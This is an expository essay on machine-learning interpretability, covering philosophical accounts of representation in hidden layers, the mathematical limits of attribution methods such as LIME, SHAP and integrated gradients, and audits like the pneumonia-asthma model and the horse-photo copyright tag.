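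*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts existing concepts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. Baker and colleagues don't consider the higher levels more correct, because each level suits a different kind of research.

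The Riverside direction easily qualifies at Level 1. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman defines as the uncertainty about one thing minus the uncertainty that remains once another is known:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose half of all applicants live in Riverside, and a reading from a hidden layer is high for 80% of them and for 20% of everyone else. Without the reading, the probability that an applicant lives there is 50%, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. With the reading, the probability is 80% or 20%, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.72 bits. The reading therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about the postcode. But the formula is symmetrical, so the postcode carries just as much information about the reading, and nobody would say that a postcode represents a hidden layer. If carrying information is enough for representation, a person's heart rate also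 represents how excited they are.

Level 2 requires a judgement about what the system is for. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, a rat is looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat has to find a route, but useful if the rat could climb out. Information about Riverside would be useful to the lender only if people there repay less often.

The format of the information matters too. Signals from the retina contain the information needed to recognise a face, but the brain has to process them a great deal before it can use it. Researchers commonly call information usable if it can be read by a linear decoder, which can only multiply and add. The Riverside reading passes that test by construction. Later layers of a network can't contain more information about the applicant than the input did, but they can make more of it usable.

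What counts as usable information depends on the decoder, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with two features stored in one number. For example, a hidden number might rise when an applicant lives in Riverside and fall by the same amount when she has recently changed jobs. If both features are rare and unrelated, a linear decoder can account for at most half of the variation in either. A decoder that can also replace negative numbers with zero recovers nearly all of it, because the features rarely occur together and so rarely cancel out. A researcher using the linear decoder would therefore underestimate what the next layer could recover.

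At Level 3, the direction represents something only if it contributes to what the network does. Researchers usually test this by intervening on the reading and checking whether the scores change. If they don't, the direction doesn't represent the postcode at Level 3, though a Level 2 researcher can still say it does. The two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the direction is a representation.

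Even proof that a system uses an internal state doesn't settle what that state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but Baker and colleagues report that researchers still dispute what the activity there represents. Similarly, if raising the reading along the Riverside direction lowers the scores, the network uses that direction, but it may be using it as a sign of low rent.

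The lack of a postcode input doesn't by itself prevent a network from representing postcodes, even though two people with identical transactions get the same reading wherever they live. The eye receives only light, and the brain has to work out from the light that a face is there. Without a postcode input, the information must have reached the hidden layer through other inputs, but this doesn't settle what the layer represents.

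### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Some Riverside readings will be misleading. For example, a woman who lives in prosperous Hillcrest but spends money as people in Riverside do will get a high Riverside reading. That reading misrepresents her if the direction stands for living in Riverside, but it is accurate if the direction stands for a pattern of spending.

At Level 1 the Hillcrest applicant need not count as an error, because one can always say that the direction represents "lives in Riverside or spends like it". Baker and colleagues make the same point about electrical sockets that look like faces. If a brain region responds to both faces and sockets, its activity carries information about "a face or something like one". Calling the response to a socket a mistake assumes that the region's function is to detect faces. At Level 3, an error is a state that makes the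 system act as if something were there when it isn't, as when a robot's hand closes on empty air. The network would make this kind of error about the Hillcrest applicant if it lowered her score as it does for people in Riverside. But calling that an error still assumes that the direction's function includes locating people, and training rewarded the network only for predicting repayment.

In *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), as Yetman quotes it, Jacqueline Harding sets three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a particular task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. The Riverside direction meets the first criterion, and it meets the second if the network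 uses the reading's information about the district when it scores applicants. Whether it meets the third depends on whether the Hillcrest reading counts as an error.

Yetman keeps versions of the first two criteria and drops the third. He proposes that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour. He claims these conditions are jointly sufficient, but takes no position on whether they are necessary. "Robust" means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. The direction would meet this condition if the network marked down people from Riverside across a wide range of incomes and ages, but probably not if it did so only for self-employed men over fifty.

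He also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from the station to the shopping centre, and it helps just as much to explain how she gets anywhere else in the city. If the bank used the same network to set overdraft limits, one would expect the Riverside direction to help explain those too.

Yetman's case against the third criterion again relies on maps. Harding, like the philosopher Nicholas Shea, holds that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman imagines a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. Another driver has a map that is wrong about everything except the highways, but he always arrives because he uses only highways. So neither accuracy nor error explains the outcome without an account of how the driver uses the map.

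That is right about explanation, but it doesn't show that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. The highway map is a map, and it misrepresents the side streets. The possibility of error matters more to a refused applicant than the other criteria, because she wants to say that the model got her wrong, and that makes sense only if something in the model could be wrong about her. If the Riverside direction merely carries information, the Hillcrest woman can complain that the bank used a poor predictor, but not that its model misrepresented where she lives.

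Yetman's conditions are stricter than ordinary usage in machine learning, where almost any state between input and output counts as a representation. He contrasts representation with a look-up table, a stored list of questions and answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 13. Similarly, a credit model that had memorised its old customers would have no basis for assessing a new one. His test is less demanding than it sounds, because if a system sorts new cases into groups by their resemblance to old ones, he counts the groups as representations.

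### How much a claim about a feature asserts

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The scale runs from the feature's presence in the hidden layer to an explanation of the network's computation, and it separates recovery, identification, substitution and causal explanation. For the Riverside direction, these four would mean roughly the following.

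| Kind of claim | What it asserts about the direction | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | A decoder can read from the hidden layer who lives in Riverside | A probe that succeeds on new applicants |
| Identification | This direction, and not a rival that fits the activations equally well, is the network's own | A test or argument that rules out the rivals |
| Substitution | A simpler component built from such directions can do the layer's work | Scores that stay the same with the replacement in place |
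| Causal explanation | The reading helps to produce the score | A change to the reading, followed by a measured change in the scores |

The sentence "we found a postcode feature in the model" could express any of these claims, and readers tend to assume the strongest. However, Shi and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Those evaluations are therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the network's own features. Even if the causal claim is true, the direction could stand for the rent rather than the postcode.

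### Inner states and models of the world

So far "representation" has meant a state inside the network. In neuroscience and machine learning, such a state counts as a representation because of what it does for the system. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls this the functional conception. He argues that AI researchers confuse it with the meaning used in philosophy of science, where representation is a relation between a model and its target, such as a scale model of a bridge and the bridge itself. To keep the two apart, he calls the inner states "learned transformations".

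Duede accepts that a trained network represents its target in the relational sense. It is a model of something, because one of its inputs denotes the applicant's income and its output denotes a risk. He doubts whether the parts in between correspond to parts of the world. In a simple regression, nearly every term has a meaning, such as the change in risk for each extra thousand euros of income. By contrast, physicists have modelled flowing liquids as points that hop around a grid in separate time steps. The model gets the flow about right, although liquids contain no grid. Duede concludes that the evidence justifies treating deep networks only as highly idealised models of this kind.

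The Riverside direction could therefore be a representation in the functional sense but not the relational one. The network may use it to calculate scores without it corresponding to anything in borrowers' lives. Since Duede wrote in early 2023, researchers have extracted large numbers of candidate features from trained networks. The survey by Shi and colleagues suggests that his caution is still reasonable, because many of those candidates have passed only the weaker tests.

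### Rationalisations or idealisations

These distinctions help with a long-running dispute about post-hoc explanations. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Critics conclude from this that a method imitating the model's answers by other means only rationalises them after the fact. They assume that a genuine explanation must match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs.

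Will Fleisher replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still helps people understand why the pressure rises when they heat a sealed can. Fleisher proposes that we regard a post-hoc explanation as an idealised model of the original system. The explanation misrepresents that system but can still provide genuine understanding of it. He is relying on representation in Duede's relational sense, which allows a good deal of distortion.

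The comparison is a good one, but physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, because they have measured real gases at high pressure. A bank that fits a simple formula around one applicant often doesn't know how far from her case it remains accurate. It also matters what the idealisation leaves out. A formula that ignores the hidden layer may give the applicant a good understanding of how her score varies with income, but she can't use it to find out whether the network has a stand-in for her postcode, because that would be in the hidden layer.

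John Zerilli goes further in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022). He grants that many explanations are incomplete and that some are unrealistic about how the network computes, but he considers this approach broadly right. We explain people in the same way. We say that a loan officer refused somebody because she thought he would move away, and we don't consider this inferior to a description of her neurons. This defence assumes that one can assign contents at a level above the mechanism without finding the vehicles that carry them. Cappelen and Dever also assign contents in this way.

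Both imaginary banks could tell the applicant that the system "considered her unsettled", and for recent movers that description fits the scores of both equally well. But only the original network keeps a separate record of this. The statement is equally true of both if it only has to fit the behaviour, but it is much better supported for the original if it is also supposed to describe what the network has learned to represent.

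Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends post-hoc explanation in science, where the case for it is stronger. He argues that researchers can learn from a structured interpretation of a model's behaviour without a complete account of its mechanism, provided they treat the explanation as approximate and test what it suggests. Suppose an attribution for a medical model highlights an unexpected substance in the blood. Biologists can test in the laboratory whether the substance matters, and if the attribution is mistaken, they lose some time. Whether the hidden layer represents the substance is secondary here, because the model serves as a source of hypotheses. A refused applicant can't rely on this defence, because banks don't run experiments to check whether the reason given in a refusal letter was right.

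Oh and Jin (2026) argue that the scientific use is limited too, because a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to justify a claim about the world. Even if the bank's new network predicts repayment very well, and an explanation correctly shows that the Riverside direction lowers the score, people in Riverside may fall behind only because the local branch sold them unsuitable loans.

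Anyone who concludes that living in Riverside itself makes people worse at repaying assumes that the network's parts correspond to causes among the borrowers. Duede found no good reason to expect such fine-grained representation. To support that conclusion, the bank would need evidence from outside the model, such as whether similar Riverside families with loans from other lenders also fell behind.

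## Mathematical limits on inferring internals from inputs and outputs

Even if philosophers agreed on what makes a hidden activation a representation, someone would still have to find out whether a given network contains one. A refused applicant cannot look inside the network, and most explanation software only submits inputs and reads the scores. Some limits on what anyone can learn this way are mathematical, so better software will not remove them.

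### How four methods calculate their scores

The four methods below all treat the model as a function f that turns a list of features x into a score.

LIME makes many copies of the applicant's data, switches off some of her features in each copy, and records the model's score for every one. It then looks for a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that comes close to those scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the formula that minimises

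Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy and z′ lists the features still switched on in it. The bracket contains the gap between the model's score and the formula's prediction. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the real applicant grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. Ω(g) penalizes complicated formulas, and in practice it caps the number of features. The explanation consists of the weights in the chosen formula.

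SHAP borrows its formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Feature j receives

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than j, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the total number of features. v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from a comparison group, so the second bracket is the change in average score from adding feature j to S. The factorials weight these changes so that φⱼ is their average over every order of adding the features one at a time.

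The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. It can miss large effects. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), where relu replaces a negative number with zero, as the imaginary bank's hidden units do. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so it attributes none of the increase to x.

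Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The position on the line, α, goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the first bracket is the distance that feature moves. In the example above, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole increase.

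SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning their feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline or comparison group. But they can divide this total differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients credits the entire output to the 1, while the Shapley value credits half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

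*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that LIME, gradients, integrated gradients, a common way of computing SHAP and four other methods each approximate the model near one input with a simpler function. The methods differ in their definition of "near" and their measure of error, but they all approximate f, the relation between inputs and scores.

### Two networks with the same answers

A lender records two yes/no flags for each applicant. The flag x1 is 1 if she has missed a payment, and x2 is 1 if her postcode is on a list of high-risk districts. The lender refuses anyone with at least one flag. Two small networks implement this policy. (They are separate from the hidden units A and B in the imaginary bank's model.)

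- Network A has hidden units relu(x1 + x2) and relu(x1 + x2 − 1), and outputs the first minus the second.
- Network B has hidden units relu(x1) and relu(x2 − x1), and outputs their sum.

An output of 1 means refusal. There are only four possible applicants:

| Applicant | x1, x2 | Hidden layer of Network A | Hidden layer of Network B | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
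| Missed payment only | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Flagged postcode only | 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both flags | 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values for the applicant with both flags come from comparing her with someone who has neither. Adding the missed payment before the postcode raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after the postcode changes nothing. The Shapley value averages these two results, so the missed payment receives ½, and by the same reasoning so does the postcode. The calculation uses only the output columns, so it gives the same result for both networks. The counterfactual explanation, that she would get the loan only if both flags disappeared, is also the same for both.

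LIME would query either network on these same four applicants. If it weighted them equally and included a constant term, its best linear formula for either network would be 0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which is wrong by 0.25 for every applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful explanation of this kind, and suggest showing users how well the formula fits.

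Giving each flag half the score is awkward even as a description of behaviour, since removing only one would not help her. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate features cannot capture some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. A single score for the pair of flags would describe this refusal better, but it would still be the same for both networks.

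Their hidden layers are quite different. Network A only counts flags. It has the same hidden activation for a person with only a missed payment as for a person with only a flagged postcode, so nothing later in the network could treat them differently. Network B does separate those two people, but it has the same activation for "both flags" as for "missed payment only". If the applicant with both flags asks whether the network recorded where she lives, the answer depends on the network. Her postcode raised the count from one to two in Network A but did not affect the hidden layer in Network B.

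No method limited to valid inputs and their outputs can tell A from B. The data from both networks are identical, so the method must return identical results, regardless of the calculation or computing power used. In statistical terms, the hidden layer is not identifiable from these observations. One could still favor one network by assuming, for instance, that training tends to produce small weights. But the conclusion about the hidden layer would then depend on that assumption, which the explanation method has not tested.

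### Inputs that no applicant could have

Integrated gradients does distinguish A from B, because it evaluates the networks at fractional values. Halfway along its line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where each flag is 0.5, Network A outputs 1 and Network B outputs 0.5. For A, the method credits each flag with ½. For B, the line runs exactly along a corner of relu(x2 − x1), where the slope is undefined. Most software sets this slope to zero, which gives all the credit to the missed payment. Setting it to one would give all the credit to the postcode. The method therefore detects a real difference between the networks, but only by using values the flags never take, and its result for B depends on a programming convention.

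Testing fractional inputs doesn't determine what the hidden layer computes either. Suppose Network C has a single hidden unit, relu(1 − x1 − x2), and outputs one minus that unit's value. This is the one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues with x1 + x2 in place of x. Networks A and C give the same output for all flag values between 0 and 1, so integrated gradients gives them identical attributions. Yet A's hidden layer distinguishes one flag from two, while C's shows only whether there are any.

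Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom of implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs always receive identical attributions. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, and that this has nothing to do with how the network is built. Training might also settle on either of two sets of weights for the same function, and they don't want the explanation to depend on which. The axiom is sensible for assigning credit, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that without it, attributions might carry information about the model's architecture. Someone who wants to know what the network has learned to represent needs information of that kind.

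SHAP satisfies the axiom, but two other attribution methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it because they pass the score backwards through the hidden layers using rules that depend on how the network is wired. The argument about A and B therefore doesn't apply to them, or to any method that reads hidden activations. These methods have access to information that could distinguish the two networks, but they may still describe the internals wrongly, and more than one description may fit the same internals.

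### One attribution for opposite behaviour

Attribution has another problem, which concerns only the model's behaviour. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and scores 0. In the comparison group, half the people earn 3,000 and the other half earn 5,000 and score 1, so the average score is 0.5. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the applicant's score minus this average, so income, the only feature, gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

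The attribution of −0.5 does not determine whether a small raise would help her, although most readers would take it to mean that a higher income would help. In one model that fits these figures, the score rises steadily as income goes from 3,000 to 5,000 euros, so any raise in that range would help. In another model with the same attribution, the score falls over the first 200 euros and then climbs to 1, so a raise of 100 euros would hurt her.

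*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, generalises this example. It concerns methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if the features do not interact, each one receives the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems need two assumptions:

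- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and part of the baseline or comparison group lies outside the small range in question.
- The lender might have used any model from a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary networks built from relu units are rich enough.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, the class contains a model with both. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and alters it further away. This changes the model's average output over the comparison group, and completeness requires the attribution to change by the same amount, so a suitable alteration can produce any attribution. Because of linearity, the same construction works for one feature among many.

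It follows that no rule for reading the attributions can be reliable. Suppose a rule has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Its specificity is how often it recognises a rising model, its sensitivity is how often it recognises a falling one, and each takes the worst case in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss meets the bound exactly, with one half for each. The same bound holds for deciding whether a feature matters at all. One study of clinical trials took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but such values cannot guarantee that conclusion.

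The worst case may never occur in practice, and the theorem doesn't show that trained networks resemble the models in its proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied averages too. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they showed that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time under the conditions they set. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They moved single features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and checked the attributions against the changes in the networks' outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of random guessing in almost every test.

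Gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method did well on the images, although each image question concerned a single pixel, and people rarely need to know about single pixels. The experiments give good reason to think the theorem matters in practice, but they also show that how badly an attribution fails depends on the method and the data.

### What an explanation rules out

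In the income example, the attribution was compatible with too many models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define an informative explanation. The definition starts with the class of functions that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. The applicant's own score rules out every function that would have given her a different score. An explanation may rule out more functions, but it counts as informative only if those that remain are, as a class, less complex.

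They use a standard measure called Rademacher complexity. Take n random applicants, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and see how closely the best function in the class can match the coins. The complexity Rₙ is the average success over many such rounds. An explanation is informative if

Rₙ(functions that match the score and the explanation) < Rₙ(functions that match the score)

The explanation "You were refused because your score was below zero" fails this test, although it is perfectly faithful to the model. An explanation that a bank invents without consulting the model also fails it.

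For gradients, we can take the function that best matches the coins and bend it in a tiny area around the applicant until its slope there agrees with the explanation. If the area is small enough, it contains none of the n other people, so the function matches the coins exactly as well as before. The explanation therefore rules out some functions without making the class less flexible.

SHAP is harder to handle because it uses scores from the whole population. But her Shapley values depend only on the average score and on the scores of people who share at least one exact feature value with her. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes/no questions, can isolate the n others in compartments too small to include any of those people. With no limit on the number of questions, the tree can match both the coins and the Shapley values.

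Günther and colleagues prove such results for several methods. In the table, an anchor is a rule such as "people with an income under 3,200 and less than three years at their address are refused", together with the share of cases in which it holds.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with limited slopes that change gradually |
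| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | No class they examined | Decision trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual that a search finds | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a limited rate of change, if the new score is included |
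| The nearest possible counterfactual | No class they examined | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The title of their paper is therefore slightly too strong. Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative even for very complex functions, because each guarantees the decision for a region around the applicant. In practice, counterfactual software searches for a nearby change that would alter the decision, but cannot guarantee that the one it finds is the nearest.

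The imaginary bank's refused applicant would have scored 0.1 with two and a half years at her address. If the score can change arbitrarily between tested points, she can't infer from this whether two years and seven months would also get her a loan. But if the bank certifies that the score never changes by more than 0.8 points per year of residence, then any figure within an eighth of a year (about six weeks) of two and a half years must also get her a loan. Günther and colleagues prove something similar for gradients, provided the bank certifies that they change only gradually in the applicant's neighbourhood.

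Large networks often lack this stability. Samek and colleagues describe a well-known image classifier that processed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed far more quickly than the score did. Günther and colleagues use a similar case, a function that stays close to a straight line but has tiny, steep wiggles, to show that gradient explanations can fail even when a model is simple overall. However, researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a model can permit informative explanations without being crude.

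One objection is that the applicant asked about a single decision and doesn't want to reconstruct the function. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method computes its explanation by probing the model at other points, so it is reasonable to ask what the explanation reveals about those points. They are right about auditors, who want to generalise, but the reply is weaker for an applicant who only wants to know when to apply again. If the bank keeps its model and the rest of her data stays the same, the advice to wait exactly six months will work, even where it counts as mathematically uninformative.

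They also find it hard to imagine that current methods would be suitable under the EU AI Act. That is a judgement about what the law ought to require. When the Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR, it did not require any guarantee about neighbouring cases.

### An input that only cancels noise

Even for a model simple enough to read directly, people can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct attribution. Suppose savings predict repayment, but the lender can only see an applicant's bank balance, x1, which is her savings plus any wages that have just arrived. It also sees the recent wages separately, as x2. When they arrived has nothing to do with whether people repay. In general terms,

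x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best model gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1, because x1 − x2 leaves exactly the signal. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to repayment, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x1. Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that suppressor variables can lead researchers who analyse brain recordings to misread their models' weights.

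An average customer has 2,000 euros in savings and 1,000 in recent wages. An applicant has the same savings but was paid more recently and has 2,000 in wages. Her balance is therefore 4,000, compared with an average of 3,000. In thousands of euros, her score is 4 − 2 = 2, which is average. SHAP gives her balance +1 and her recent wages −1. Both numbers are faithful to the model. But if the lender told her that recent wages had counted against her, she would naturally conclude that people with recent wages are worse at repaying, which is false.

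A suppressor is the opposite of a surface correlate, because the model uses it even though it is not correlated with the output. In a linear model, one can avoid the misunderstanding by reporting how strongly each input varies with the output, which is zero for recent wages. But that report leaves out an input the model uses. The first section raised the same choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

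The function x1 − x2 alone is not enough to identify x2 as a suppressor. One also has to know that the balance contains the wages and that the wages are unrelated to savings. Similarly, if a network lowers its score when a hidden unit is active, that unit doesn't necessarily stand for something risky, because the network may be using it to correct another unit.

### Equally accurate models

Networks A and B gave the same answers for every possible applicant, but a lender's models more often give the same answers only on its past records. Suppose the people in those records who had missed a payment were exactly the people with a flagged postcode. A model that uses only missed payments, one that uses only postcodes and one that averages the two would fit the records equally well. The random starting weights might determine which one the lender gets.

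All three models give the same refusal to an applicant with both flags. The explanations attribute that refusal entirely to the missed payment in the payment model, entirely to the postcode in the postcode model, and equally to both in the averaging model. They conflict because the training data could not separate the flags. Each explanation is faithful to its own model, so a better explanation method would not remove the conflict. The models also disagree about an applicant who has only the flagged postcode, so the lender would eventually notice the difference if such people applied.

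In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations can differ between equally accurate models even when the predictions are the same. They take this point from earlier research and don't test it themselves. They work for Guide Labs, a company that promotes its own interpretable model. They propose building a fixed vocabulary of concepts into the model during training, which standardises the terms of an explanation, but the weights still depend on the training run.

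So if the lender tells the applicant "we refused you because of your postcode", that may be true of the deployed model, but the model's reliance on postcode may also be an accident of how the lender trained it.

### What direct queries can settle

None of these results prevents people from answering narrow questions about a model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until the answer is clear. To find out whether a feature matters near an applicant, one can try random values of that feature within the chosen range and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change by more than L for each unit of the feature, then n queries detect an effect of size ε over a range of width δ with a probability of

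1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries find the effect 92% of the time. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels where a watermark appears, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features, and the method depends on knowing L. Without a limit of this kind, the score might jump between any two tested points. Günther and colleagues draw a parallel conclusion about explanations: if each one is uninformative for a class of functions, collecting more of them doesn't help.

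These results support Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants test altered versions of their own data. With two flags, four queries reveal the lender's entire policy. The applicant with both flags would learn that paying off her arrears won't be enough, and that a flagged postcode leads to refusal by itself, which a discrimination lawyer would want to know first. She could not learn either fact from an attribution of one half to each flag.

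A correct account of behaviour is often enough, and Sundararajan and colleagues describe the aim of attribution as understanding a network's input–output behaviour. The hidden layers of Networks A and B would start to matter to the lender if it changed the inputs. If it recorded a late payment as half a missed one, and a postcode on the edge of a listed district as half a flag, an applicant with both would score 1 in Network A and 0.5 in Network B, though their scores had matched for every previous applicant. The lender could discover this by testing the new values, but to predict it from the old records, it would have to know what the hidden units compute.

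## Audits of working models and the features they relied on

An auditor could test the lender's model on every combination of its two yes/no flags, but a hospital can't test its network on every possible X-ray, and it doesn't know beforehand which features will matter. People auditing the network need a lead, such as an attribution map or an unexplained gap between two groups of patients, and then they have to check it. The leads in the best-known audits were good, but some of the checks were much stronger than others. Not all of the audited models were neural networks.

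### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

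The reason was a rule produced by another program, which was less accurate but whose rules people could read. According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the prediction would have denied them that treatment.

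The researchers knew how to remove this problem from a neural network, for example by deleting asthma from its inputs. They set the networks aside because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

The evidence that the networks had learned the asthma rule is indirect. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks "certainly" had, since the simpler program had, but in his slides for a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana wrote "probably". "Probably" is more accurate, because the 2015 paper reports no test of whether the networks had learned the rule. A simple test would have been to change "no asthma" to "asthma" in real patients' records and see whether the predicted risk fell, just as the rejected tutor reapplied with a later date of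 birth. That would have settled whether the networks had learned the asthma rule, but not whether they had learned other patterns that nobody had thought of.

Two decades later, the team returned to the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features. Anyone can plot and read these parts. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model was almost as accurate as they were.

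The asthma term lowered the predicted risk again, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had missed the last two. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this. They investigated another curve because of its odd shape and discovered that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently considered such rates normal and entered them as zero.

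These curves are the model itself, so there is no separate explanation that might be unfaithful. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, but the curve doesn't show whether she should, because the same term can be sound evidence for one use and a shortcut for another. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the original model is right for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

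### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to test such programs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small edge patterns from different areas of the picture and feeds the summary into a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100.

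Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the score to the pixels, produced very different attribution maps for the two models. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the bottom left corner of the photograph, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

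When the researchers then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output. This is strong evidence, partly because these results would hold even if relevance propagation, which produced the map, were a poor method in general.

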